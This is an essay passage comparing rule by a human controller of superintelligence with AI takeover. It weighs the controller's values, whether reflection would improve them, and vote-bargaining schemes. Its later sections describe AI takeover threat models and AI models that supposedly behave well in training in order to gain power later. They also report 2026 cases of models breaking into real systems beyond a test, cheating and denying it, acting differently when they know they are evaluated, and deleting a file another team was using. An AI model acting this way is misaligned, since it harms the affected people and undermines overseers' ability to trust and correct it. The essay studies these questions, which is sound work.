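*U* = ln *x* + *w* ln *y*

The logarithm (ln) means that each doubling of wealth brings the same benefit, so each extra dollar matters less than the last. The weight *w* is how much the controller cares about everyone else combined, compared with 1 for themselves. An extra dollar is worth 1/*x* when spent on the controller and *w*/*y* when spent on others. The controller does best by making these values equal, so *y* = *wx*, and others receive a share of *w*/(1 + *w*).

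If *w* is 0.001, the controller cares a thousand times more about themselves than about the rest of humanity combined, and spends about 0.1 percent on others. But if the controller has a million times today's world output, that 0.1 percent is a thousand times today's output. World output is about $14,000 a year per person, so each person could have roughly $14 million a year if the population didn't grow. Even a weight of one millionth would leave people about as rich on average as they are today.

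The same kind of arithmetic gives some support to Herd's preference for one ruler over several rivals. In the essay *Moral public goods*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble is 10,000 times as rich as a peasant, and cares as much about all the peasants together as about themselves. No noble gives anything away, because although a dollar is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant, the noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about themselves. Yet every noble would support a heavy tax on all nobles, because the peasants would get a thousand dollars for each dollar a noble paid.

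A single ruler with the same feelings and all the nobles' income would not need a tax. The nobles' total income is ten times the peasants', so the ruler would give away 45 percent of it to make the two totals equal. The peasants would then be five and a half times as rich as before.

### When the arithmetic fails

These results depend on the logarithm, which assumes that people care less and less about having more, but some people might not. Forethought imagines, for example, someone who collects galaxies the way others collect stamps. If the controller's utility is linear, meaning that each extra dollar is worth as much as the last, *U* = *x* + 0.001*y*. A dollar is then worth a thousand times as much to the controller when they keep it, so they give nothing away, however rich they become.

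Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) models this problem with people who can buy three things. They soon have enough ordinary comforts, but they always want more simulated copies of themselves. They also place a tiny value on something everyone wants, such as new civilizations full of happy people, but they value a dollar's worth of copies 5 billion times as much. The table shows how they would spend $100 trillion.

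| Who decides | Comforts | Copies of themselves | Happy civilizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, each acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who agree on a plan | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

If everyone agrees to contribute, each person gives up one dollar and $10 billion goes to happy civilizations. Each person gains from this even if they value a dollar spent on happy civilizations 5 billion times less than a dollar spent on themselves. A single controller has nobody to make such an agreement with, so they spend nothing on happy civilizations.

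The figure of 5 billion is an illustration. Forethought considers ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and ratios of a few billion somewhat plausible. It is also unsure that people's wants are linear. People today often behave as if they had set aside a fixed share of their money for good causes, however much help it can buy. A controller who did this would give the same percentage even if a superintelligence made helping a million times cheaper, though the money would then buy a million times more help.

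If *w* is zero, the controller gives nothing, even with logarithmic utility. If the controller wants to hurt people, abundance makes that cheap too. In an economy a million times the size of today's, a controller who spent 0.1 percent of output on tormenting their enemies would be spending a thousand times today's world output.

A desire for status can have a similar effect in someone who wishes nobody harm. Suppose the controller with a *w* of 0.001 also likes being richer than other people, and gives the ratio between their wealth and everyone else's a weight of *s*:

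*U* = ln *x* + *w* ln *y* + *s* ln(*x*/*y*) = (1 + *s*) ln *x* + (*w* − *s*) ln *y*

If *s* is larger than *w*, the controller prefers other people to be poorer, and an *s* of 0.002 would be enough. Goodwill this small makes a controller generous only if almost nothing competes with it.

A controller might not seek status through wealth, though. Herd thinks most people would rather spend eternity as a great hero than as a great villain if both were equally easy, and a hero might take pride in having rich subjects. The *Open Thread* post also points out that people can have different kinds of status, as Jeff Bezos and Dolly Parton do.

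A desire for obedience is harder to reconcile with other people's interests, because even with a superintelligence, a controller can't share power without giving some of it up. A controller who loved being in charge might give everyone $14 million a year but no vote. They might even withhold the money, because people that rich would have little reason to work as servants.

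## Would a controller's values improve with reflection?

A controller who loves being in charge might feel differently after a thousand years of thought. In *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka accepts that Putin has done terrible things, but asks what Putin would want if he were safe, much wiser and able to learn any fact he liked.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* illustrates this kind of question with the example of a friend who asks you for orange juice when the refrigerator contains only lemonade. You bring the lemonade, because your friend would have asked for it if they had known. A person's wishes could also change if they had more time to think, more self-knowledge or more self-control. Someone who wants revenge on another family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to a society. Someone who wants to ban green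 shoes for everyone's good might see a record of their emotions and discover that they simply resent people who wear them.

### Habryka's case

Habryka claims only that the traits people call evil, such as those of a dictator or a scammer, don't make someone's considered wishes worse than those of a random non-human mammal or a current language model left to itself. He doesn't believe that all minds would reach the same morality if they thought for long enough. He expects most animals and AI systems to end up far from human values, and accepts that humans might end up far from each other.

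Habryka points to the affections and tastes that Putin shares with most people, but he also argues that dictators' actions are a poor guide to what they want. He cites *The Dictator's Handbook*, in which the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith argue that a ruler who depends on a few supporters has to buy them off and crush rivals, whatever he would prefer. Habryka doubts that Putin enjoys faking elections or disposing of disloyal generals.

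Habryka also considers the worst outcome, a ruler who tortures his enemies forever. A ruler who hated a man called Bob could have him tortured on Earth for eternity while trillions of people lived happily on other planets. Even thousands of such victims would be a tiny fraction of everyone alive. To make the future bad overall, the ruler would have to keep creating new victims, such as trillions of copies of Bob. Habryka thinks this would take a rare kind of fanaticism, and that people who have it are too irrational to hold on to power.

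This argument is about the total, and it does not protect Bob. It also assumes that other people's happiness can make up for what happens to him. One commenter would rather have no future at all than a paradise in which one person suffers as much as physically possible. Habryka asks another commenter with similar views to imagine a wonderful life interrupted by a tenth of a second of torture every 10,000 years. Most people would accept that life. The commenter replies that torture without end may be worse than the same amount of torture in separate moments, and that one person's happiness may not cancel out another's pain.

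Habryka is more than 90 percent confident that Putin wouldn't fill the universe with people to terrorize, and puts the chance that Putin values torture for its own sake at about 3 percent. One critic guesses that between 5 and 50 percent of people would still value the suffering of others after gaining godlike knowledge and security. Both have little evidence for their estimates, because nobody has ever gone through anything like that change.

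### Would a taste for domination survive?

Thane Ruthenis, another commenter on Habryka's essay, thinks plenty of people enjoy power over others for its own sake. In Ruthenis's view, they get a different pleasure from terrorizing someone than from being admired, and they like having a group of people they are allowed to be cruel to. If so, a ruler who no longer needed to frighten anyone might keep doing it.

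One reply is that such people really want the feeling, which a superintelligence could give them without any victims. A commenter suggests testing this by asking whether they would still want the thing if it stopped making them feel good. People stop watching a film they don't enjoy, but parents look after a sick child even when the work is miserable. If bullying is more like watching films, a harmless substitute might satisfy bullies. Habryka doubts this reply because the same reasoning would imply that every wish is a wish for pleasure, and he thinks most people would refuse a life of artificial bliss.

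Habryka relies more on an argument about scale. He thinks a ruler who likes terrorizing people might keep some around, but probably wouldn't want more of them as his resources grew. Critics ask why a ruler's kindness would grow with his resources either. Ruthenis imagines a selfish ruler who stores most of the universe's resources to prolong his own life and keeps a small court whose members live and die as he pleases. There would then be about as much terror as happiness. Habryka answers that nearly everyone wants children, who will want children of their own, and that this alone would eventually fill the cosmos. This would happen only if the ruler let the children leave his court.

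Hatred of one person may also lead to suffering on a larger scale. A commenter describes someone so obsessed with hurting Bob that no amount of pain is enough. Once Bob is suffering as much as one person can, the only way to hurt him more is to make another Bob. Habryka thinks a person who reflected on this would recognize it as a compulsion and want to be rid of it. The commenter agrees that some people would, but thinks others would realize that Bob would suffer less if they stopped hating him, and so would make sure they never stopped.

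### Would a believer still want hell?

Some cruel wishes depend on beliefs about the world. If a man wants sinners to burn only because he thinks God commands it, he should change his mind when he learns that there is no God. Habryka expects most such wishes to disappear in this way, since true beliefs are so useful that few people would choose to keep false ones.

Ruthenis replies that hell may have become part of what the man means by a just world. If so, he might lose his faith and still feel that something was wrong with a universe where the wicked went unpunished. Another commenter points out that a controller of superintelligence would practically be a god. Someone who had always thought that a god has the right to send people to hell could decide that this was now their role.

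In the survey discussed in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a substantial minority of British and Chinese respondents wanted to create a hell, even though the essay describes both countries as majority atheist or agnostic. People therefore don't seem to need religion to want one. This wish also correlated only weakly with sadism (0.25), so many of those who had it were probably not unusually cruel.

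But the survey recorded quick answers to strange questions, and reflection might change them. The researchers excluded about two thirds of the original 3,082 participants for failing checks on attention, honesty or consistency. Even those who passed had not spent a day, let alone a century, thinking about what "forever" means.

The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* with a fantasy of making Hitler suffer as if in hell, yet he has also argued that nobody truly deserves punishment. His impulse conflicts with his considered opinion, and to work out what he would "really" want, we have to decide which one counts. Arbital concedes that giving people more self-control raises the question of which parts of the self should control the others. Most people would probably choose Sapolsky's considered opinion, but a fanatic might regard pity as the impulse to overcome.

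### Does the order matter?

One of Habryka's critics imagines Hitler gaining both perfect knowledge and the power to rewrite his own mind. If he gains the knowledge first, he learns that Jews did not cause Germany's troubles and gives up his antisemitism in embarrassment. If he gains the power first, he worries that new ideas might corrupt him and makes his hatred permanent before he learns anything.

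Hitler might have given up his hatred of Jews if he had learned that it rested on a mistake. If he hated them only because he thought they were harming Germany, it would have made no sense to keep the hatred regardless of the facts, since locking in a mistaken belief about how to protect Germany would have defeated his purpose. But he may also have come to enjoy feeling superior, and correcting the belief would not have removed that enjoyment.

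The order of people's experiences can affect the values they end up with, even if they make no mistakes. Many people dislike coffee at first, drink it anyway and come to love it. They are glad they persisted, while people who never tried it don't miss it. Neither group has any reason to switch, so more thought wouldn't make their preferences converge. If people can acquire a taste for cruelty or compassion in the same way, different experiences could permanently give two copies of the same controller different characters.

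New knowledge can also leave a wish with several possible meanings. Someone might love "heat" in food without knowing that warmth and spiciness are different things. Once they find out, they could decide they had always liked warmth, spiciness, both or neither. Similarly, a nationalist ruler who learned that he could copy minds or redesign bodies would have to decide what now counted as his people.

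Gradual change brings another danger. In a thought experiment by the writer Scott Alexander, Gandhi refuses a fortune to take a pill that would make him a murderer. But he accepts a million dollars to take one that makes him 1 percent less opposed to murder, because he can do a lot of good with the money. This makes the second pill easier to accept, and so on. He agrees to each pill, though at the start he would have been horrified by the person he ends up becoming.

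An ideal procedure could deal with some of this by trying every possible order and acting only on wishes that came out the same each time. But a real controller would go through only one order, and would not know how the others would have turned out unless they thought to ask.

### Would people lock in their present values?

A controller could also use a superintelligence to make sure they never changed their mind. Religious believers might do this for fear of losing their faith. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanatics are especially likely to do it, because they regard doubt as evil. It adds that some fanatics might endorse their values even after ideal reflection.

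Decent people also have a reason to lock in their values. Someone who cares about others might not want to risk becoming a person who doesn't, and could order the AI to restore their present mind if they ever began building torture chambers. This would protect their good values, but it would also preserve their mistakes, such as indifference to digital minds.

Habryka thinks the essay on fanaticism greatly exaggerates how rigid people are. He points out that many people caught up in extreme movements leave them or mellow once their surroundings change, and that most religious fundamentalists believe what they do because the people around them believe it. Millions of Germans who had cheered for Hitler lived peacefully in a democracy a few years later, which gives his view some support.

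Those Germans had lost a war, though, and foreign armies occupied their country. Nobody could change a controller's surroundings against their will. If fanatics give up their beliefs mainly when others push back, a fanatic who could silence everyone else might never give them up.

A controller might not even learn the facts. The essay describes an AI that tries to fulfil its user's expectations instead of correcting them. For a religious believer, it might build a heaven and a hell that match the scriptures and let them think God had made both. The believer would then have what looked like overwhelming evidence for their faith. An honest AI wouldn't do this on its own initiative, but an obedient one might if its controller asked for a world in which their religion was true.

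### If values are fragile, are humans safe from each other?

Even a controller who reflected carefully and had no wish to hurt anyone might create a future that other people considered worthless. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reaches this possibility through a standard argument for fearing AI, which Yudkowsky calls the fragility of value. Yudkowsky thinks that losing just one value, such as a dislike of boredom, could make the whole future worthless. An AI with every human value except that one might find the single best experience and replay it forever.

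The reasoning behind this is a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it. Among fruits, for example, sweeter ones tend to provide more energy, so choosing by sweetness works quite well. But someone who searched all possible substances for the sweetest would find an artificial sweetener that provides almost no energy. Similarly, two sets of values may agree about everything in ordinary life, but a superintelligence would search a far larger range of possible futures, and the one that scored highest by the first set might be no better than a random one by the second.

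Carlsmith points out that this argument applies to humans as well as AI. Humans' values differ from each other, and by more than whether they include a dislike of boredom. Some of his friends would be happy with a universe that repeats the best experience forever, or one where everybody lives in a pleasant simulation. Yudkowsky gives both as examples of worthless futures. If these friends still felt that way after reflection, a future they designed would be as worthless to Yudkowsky as one designed by an unaligned AI.

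He borrows Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco area, which share a track for several stops, then separate and end up on opposite sides of the map. Utilitarians and religious believers agree that people should give to charity and not rob the poor. With unlimited power, a utilitarian might fill the universe with drugged rats, and a believer might have everyone sing hymns in giant jewelled cubes. Even people who read the same books and support the same charities can disagree this much. Those who want to maximize happiness would ideally fill the universe with bliss, while those who want only to minimize suffering might prefer it empty.

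The idea that humans would come to agree if they thought for long enough is, in Carlsmith's words, a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Humans have similar brains and upbringings, but nobody has shown that these are similar enough to produce agreement. Many people mainly want good things for themselves and their families, and two perfectly consistent egoists would still disagree about who should get them.

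Taken to its limit, the argument implies that nobody could trust anyone else with the future, or even themselves after reading a book that changed them slightly. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks many humans would do far better than an AI that fills the universe with paperclips, and suggests that the argument from fragility may be too strong. But anyone who uses it to show that almost any AI would ruin the future needs to explain why almost any human wouldn't.

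Replaying one blissful experience forever might waste most of the universe's potential, but it wouldn't hurt anyone. The fragility of value is therefore more a reason to doubt that a kind controller would achieve a very good future than a reason to expect a terrible one.

### Would it help to combine everyone's wishes?

If one person's considered wishes are so unreliable, it may seem safer to combine everyone's. Yudkowsky originally proposed this, and the "coherent" in coherent extrapolated volition refers mainly to what different people would agree on. According to Arbital, the AI would act where nearly everyone's considered wishes agreed, such as on preventing human extinction, and leave people alone where their wishes differed, such as on pizza toppings.

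People would still disagree about some important things after reflection. One way to settle these disagreements is Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament, where each person has a delegate and the delegates bargain. A small group can use most of its influence on the issue it cares about most, so a few animal rights activists could protect animals if nobody else felt strongly about harming them.

Thomas Cederborg noticed that the same arrangement helps people who want to hurt others. In Bostrom's version, delegates bargain as if a random one of them would become dictator should they fail to agree. Suppose 1 percent of people sincerely want everyone else to go to hell, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven counts as 1 and an empty universe as 0, the lottery is worth this much to everyone else:

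0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

The other 99 percent would rather have nothing than enter this lottery, so the 1 percent can demand the entire future in return for not creating hell. If hell were 1,000 times as bad, the lottery would be worth about −9, and the majority would even agree to a milder hell to avoid the risk of the full one. A more hateful group therefore gets more from the bargain. The lottery itself would probably have produced a heaven, but the bargain replaces a small risk of disaster with a certain loss.

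In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to start the bargaining from a random dictator. Simple majority rule would not solve the problem, because 51 percent could do whatever they liked to the rest. Cederborg suggests giving each person a say over wishes that concern them. For example, a wish about Steve would count only if it showed concern for his welfare or he approved of counting it. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* goes further and argues that the danger is inherent in any AI that does what a group wants.

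Cederborg's rule would also protect people from a single controller if the controller ordered the AI to ignore any wish to harm someone. But a controller who wanted to harm someone would have no reason to give that order.

### Would a controller reflect at all?

These arguments all concern what a person would want after ideal reflection, but a controller might never go through it. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Habryka's essay, worries about this more than about where reflection would lead. He thinks that if Putin had all the power, the most likely outcome would be something much dumber than his extrapolated volition. People dislike changing their minds, and they may not listen to an AI that contradicts their convictions or implies they are bad.

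Habryka finds it hard to imagine that a controller like Putin would go centuries without making himself smarter. He says Putin is competent, understands the value of intelligence and information, and probably doesn't want to die. Putin could make the changes as slowly as he liked, and Habryka thinks he would be unlikely to choose to become less intelligent.

But someone can become much more intelligent without examining their values. A ruler might study physics, economics and military strategy for a thousand years and never ask whether he had been right to invade his neighbour. Another commenter expects narcissists to find reflection painful and to seek more admiration instead. If such a person asked a superintelligence how to build a bigger monument, it would have no reason to ask him whether he deserved one.

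Habryka grants part of this. He uses Putin as an example of someone who has an aligned superintelligence and so avoids stupid mistakes. He says that most of the ways Putin might really gain power would go much worse, and his argument isn't meant to cover those.

Timing is also a problem. In the theory, people reflect before the AI acts, but a new controller would probably start giving orders on the first day, while still frightened of rivals and angry at old enemies. If they ordered a massacre that week and regretted it a century later, the improvement in their values would come too late to save the victims.

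## Is any human controller better than an unaligned AI?

Habryka and Herd both defend human control by comparing it with an unaligned AI, so even a bad controller could be the better option. For example, a ruler who ordered a massacre in the first week might still be better than an AI that killed everyone. In *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson makes the same comparison but leans towards human takeover being worse. Davidson, who works at Forethought, first published the argument as rough notes on LessWrong, a discussion website, and Forethought published an edited version under the same title.

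### Would an AI be kinder than a random person?

Davidson first compares how humans and AI systems get their characters. Evolution favored our ancestors for being selfish when they could get away with it, and selfish people often still benefit. AI companies, in contrast, can choose what to reward. They train a model on human writing, which contains plenty of cruelty, but then reward it for being helpful, honest and harmless. They can also watch it constantly and try to monitor its thinking, which nobody can do with a child.

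He thought the models of early 2025 were already nicer, more patient and more honest than people. He expected future AI to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would, though he didn't rule out that it would seek power.

Some experiments from the time support him. A commenter on the original essay lists several in which language models played the same games as people. GPT-3.5 cooperated in about 65 percent of prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37 percent for humans. In a game about donating to others, successive generations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to cooperate, but GPT-4o's stopped cooperating altogether. The commenter adds that the models had nothing to gain or lose by being generous.

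Davidson also worried that companies, which were running out of human writing to train on, would increasingly train later models on tasks such as programming, with a computer scoring the results. This training rewards an AI for making steady progress, using resources well and ignoring whatever the task doesn't require. An AI with only those drives might use the future for something very efficient that was worth nothing to anyone.

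### How does seizing power change the comparison?

Most people would never try to take over the world, and an AI might not either. We therefore need to compare the humans who would seize power with the AI systems that would.

Seizing power is a reason to think worse of either a human or an AI. Davidson expects a person who seized power to be self-obsessed and probably to have malevolent traits. An AI's makers will presumably train it not to seize power, so if it does, their training has failed in at least one respect and may have failed in others.

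It may hurt the AI's side more, because we know less about what an AI would value. Most humans like friendship, games and love, but an AI could turn out to care about almost anything. Suppose we score values on a scale where humans average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and AI systems average 1, so they are typically better, but with a standard deviation of 3. If both sets of scores follow bell curves and any human or AI scoring below −2 would seize power, the results are as follows.

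| | Humans | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0 | 1 |
| Share who would seize power | 2% | 16% |
| Average score of those who would | −2.4 | −3.6 |

Although the typical AI is better than the typical human, an AI that seizes power is worse than a human who does. This is because AI systems vary more than humans, so many more of them fall far below the cut-off at which they would seize power.

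The bell curve exaggerates this because it has no lower limit. An AI with pointless goals could make the future worthless, but unlike a cruel human, it would have no reason to make it worse than that. If a worthless future scores −3 and no AI does worse, the average for AI systems that seize power rises to −2.8.

Humans could also gain control without a coup. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably obeys. Most of that risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader teaming up with an AI company. An autocrat whose country won the race wouldn't have to seize anything, so we would learn little about him from the victory. But he would already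 have survived the politics that Althaus and Baumann think favour malevolent people.

Theft would select for worse controllers. A commenter on LessWrong points out that if a company built a superintelligence but failed to secure it, whoever was willing and able to steal it might end up controlling it.

### Disobedient or bad?

Davidson thinks a cut-off based on values is not quite right. Almost anyone with ambitious goals could achieve more of them with more power, including someone who wants to end poverty. Respect for the law and for other people's freedom stops most people from seizing power. Similarly, an AI might seize power because its makers failed to make it obedient, even if they succeeded in making it kind. A seizure of power would then be strong evidence of disobedience but only moderate evidence of bad values.

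Suppose, in the same example, that the same shares of humans and AI systems seize power, but now because they score lowest on respect for limits. Let *r* be the correlation between this respect and the quality of their values. The average values score of those who seize power is then about −2.4*r* for humans and 1 − 4.6*r* for AI systems.

| Correlation (*r*) | Humans who seize power | AI systems that seize power |
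|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| 0.6 | −1.4 | −1.7 |
| 1 | −2.4 | −3.6 |

The AI is the better controller if the correlation *r* is below about 0.45. The correlation could also differ between humans and AIs. If ruthless people are much more likely than others to attempt a coup, while an AI's obedience has little to do with its kindness, Davidson's conclusion is plausible. But nobody has measured either correlation for an attempt to take over the world.

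Whether an AI tries to take over also depends on opportunity. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* assumes that an AI would attempt a takeover only if it thought it had a realistic chance of succeeding. If many AI systems would disobey but only one ever gets the chance, its success is better evidence about its circumstances than about its values.

### Replies to Davidson

A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* concluded, with a lot of uncertainty, that these arguments make human takeover look better in expectation. The commenter adds that people at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on preventing vast suffering, had often discussed the question.

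Another commenter, evhub, thinks the answer depends on how hard it is to give an AI good values. In evhub's view, Davidson is right if it is easy, but if it is hard, an AI that took over would probably have terrible values. The commenter expected it to become harder as companies trained models more on achieving results.

Davidson replied that this difficulty clearly affects how likely a takeover is, and asked whether it also affects how bad one would be. evhub thinks it affects both. If so, a takeover is a sign that the problem was hard. Suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and an AI takes over 5 percent of the time if the problem is easy and 50 percent of the time if it is hard. A takeover is then ten times as likely if the problem is hard, so after a takeover there is a 91 percent chance that the problem was hard.

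Critics also doubt that rewarding good behaviour produces good values. One cites a program that was supposed to identify tumours but learned to identify rulers, which often appeared in the photographs of tumours. Another argues that a sufficiently capable AI would behave perfectly in training whatever its goals, because that would be the best way to get power later, so nobody could infer its goals from the rewards it earned.

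Davidson expects AI to care about things humans would recognize, because humans and AI divide the world into similar concepts. There is some evidence against this. Researchers have described in plain language what part of a neural network does, then replaced that part with something that does what the description says. According to one commenter, the replacement often doesn't work.

A reply in Davidson's favour is that someone deciding whether to work on making AI obedient should compare a future where the work barely fails with one where it barely succeeds, because those are the futures people can still change. If the work barely failed, the AI would be more likely to keep some human values than one chosen at random.

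None of this settles whether people should voluntarily give control to an AI. Critics call the view that they should "handoverism". Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites an estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports it. If people handed over power willingly, an AI's rule would not be evidence that its training had failed, though they could still be wrong about its values.

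### How well do AI models behave now?

Davidson's claim that current models are kind and honest looks weaker at the end of 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking challenge on a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and switched off the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the challenge and took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In later simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorized attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models (AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026).

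AISI tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

Such incidents may be rare in ordinary use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. The testers had wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found nothing else as serious. Even so, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low".

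The newest models differ widely in how often they cheat on ordinary tasks, which Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes an agent that deleted a large file another team was still using when it had to free up space in shared storage. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. A company can apparently train an AI to cheat rarely, at least in tests.

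But some models behave differently when they know someone is testing them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the instructions mentioned that the task measured agents' behaviour. The same change in instructions hardly affected the older Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without the mention and 53 percent with it. peralice calls the findings very tentative. Fable 5.2 had also sometimes misdescribed its solutions so that they looked honest.

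Anthropic's own audits also suggest this. In 43 percent of the audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, researchers found internal signs that awareness of being tested had shaped what the model did, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for not estimating how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. An AI about to take over the world would know that it had more to gain than a test score, so its test results may be a poor guide to what it would do.

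People also cheat, deceive themselves and behave better when others are watching. The evidence from 2026 therefore makes AI models look more like humans than Davidson thought, but not clearly worse. Most of the misconduct came from trying too hard to complete a task, and none of these reports describes a model hurting people for pleasure. This fits Davidson's distinction between disobedience and bad values. But the two may not stay separate. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports that, in an Anthropic study from August, models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misconduct.

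### Who is likelier to kill everyone?

The risk of extinction is the strongest argument for human control. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and that the expected result is human extinction. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo also considers extinction the default outcome. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, he argues that an AI wouldn't have to hate anyone to cause it, because it could achieve its goals better without us.

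Hardly any competent person wants humanity to die out. One of Davidson's critics argues that once people's physical needs are met, most of what they want involves other people. They may want to be loved or to be feared by everyone, and both require other people to be alive.

Another commenter replies that no human has ever had enough power to test this. Hitler protected his inner circle while murdering millions of others, but he needed that circle. If he could have replaced anyone on Earth with an AI he liked better, he might have killed more than 95 percent of humanity. The commenter also expects AI companions to be funnier, friendlier and more attractive than people, so a ruler might not miss humans. The first commenter thinks most rulers would still prefer real people.

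### Who is likelier to cause suffering?

An indifferent AI would have no wish to torment anyone, and making people suffer doesn't help with most goals. Humans have many motives for making others suffer, including revenge, envy, religious belief and sexual pleasure. Davidson therefore considers a human more likely than such an AI to do something truly evil. Sadists may be rare, but far more people want revenge.

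An AI that was indifferent to pain could still cause suffering, because it would do nothing to prevent pain in digital minds that were useful to it. An AI with almost the right values could also be more dangerous than one with alien values. If it learned that humans must exist, but not that they should be happy, it might keep billions of them alive in misery.

Like Habryka, one commenter thinks that most of the universe might be pretty good even under a cruel ruler, because few people care what happens in other galaxies. Another commenter finds this far too hopeful, because many people have ugly opinions about how everyone ought to live, and a selfish ruler might hoard the universe's resources, as Ruthenis imagines.

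### Who is likelier to rule forever, or waste the future?

A human controller is more likely than an unaligned AI to want subjects. Someone who wants worship and submission needs other people to provide them, so they might keep people alive but could also keep them in servitude. An AI would probably keep humans alive only if it had some use for them or cared about them.

Human rule may be easier to escape than rule by an unaligned AI, though. A ruler could die, fall in love or change his mind, and one commenter can imagine all but the very worst human takeovers eventually leading to something good. Davidson replies that a ruler would ask the superintelligence how to stay in power, which might leave a change of heart as the only hope.

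The two sides disagree most about how much value would be lost if an AI took over. Critics expect it to use the universe for something worthless, while Davidson expects it to have broadly good goals and create a lot of value even if it wastes much of the future. He also considers competence very important, because a human ruler might ruin everything through one stupid mistake, such as threatening a rival power and having to carry out the threat. An AI able to seize the world would be too clever for that, but a human who took an AI's advice could avoid the mistake too.

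### Which outcome matters most?

The ranking depends on how likely each outcome is and how much one cares about it. The percentages below are invented. The last outcome, vast suffering, has a value of −*k*, meaning that it is *k* times as bad as a very good future is good.

| Outcome | Value | Unaligned AI | Human controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very good future | 1 | 15% | 40% |
| Comfortable but permanent subjection | 0.2 | 5% | 45% |
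| Extinction | 0 | 79% | 10% |
| Vast and lasting suffering | −*k* | 1% | 5% |

The average value is 0.16 − 0.01*k* for the AI and 0.49 − 0.05*k* for the human, so the human is better if *k* is below about 8 and the AI is better above that.

Someone who cares most about human survival would choose the human in either case, since extinction is about eight times as likely under the AI, while someone who cares most about preventing suffering would choose the AI. The value of subjection matters less. The commenter who brought up Hitler thinks a world of powerless survivors might be little better, ethically, than extinction, but counting subjection as 0 just means the ranking changes at about 6 instead of about 8.

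Davidson's optimism about AI matters more. Suppose an AI that seized power had a 50 percent chance of producing a very good future, a 10 percent chance of subjection, a 39 percent chance of causing extinction and still a 1 percent chance of vast suffering. Its average would be 0.52 − 0.01*k*, which is higher than the human's for any *k*. Someone who cared mainly about lost value would then switch to the AI, but someone who cared mainly about survival would still choose the human.

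With the percentages in the table and a *k* of 5, the human controller averages 0.24 and the AI 0.11. Someone who accepted those numbers could prefer human control, as Herd does, while believing that it is five times as likely as AI control to end in the worst outcome.
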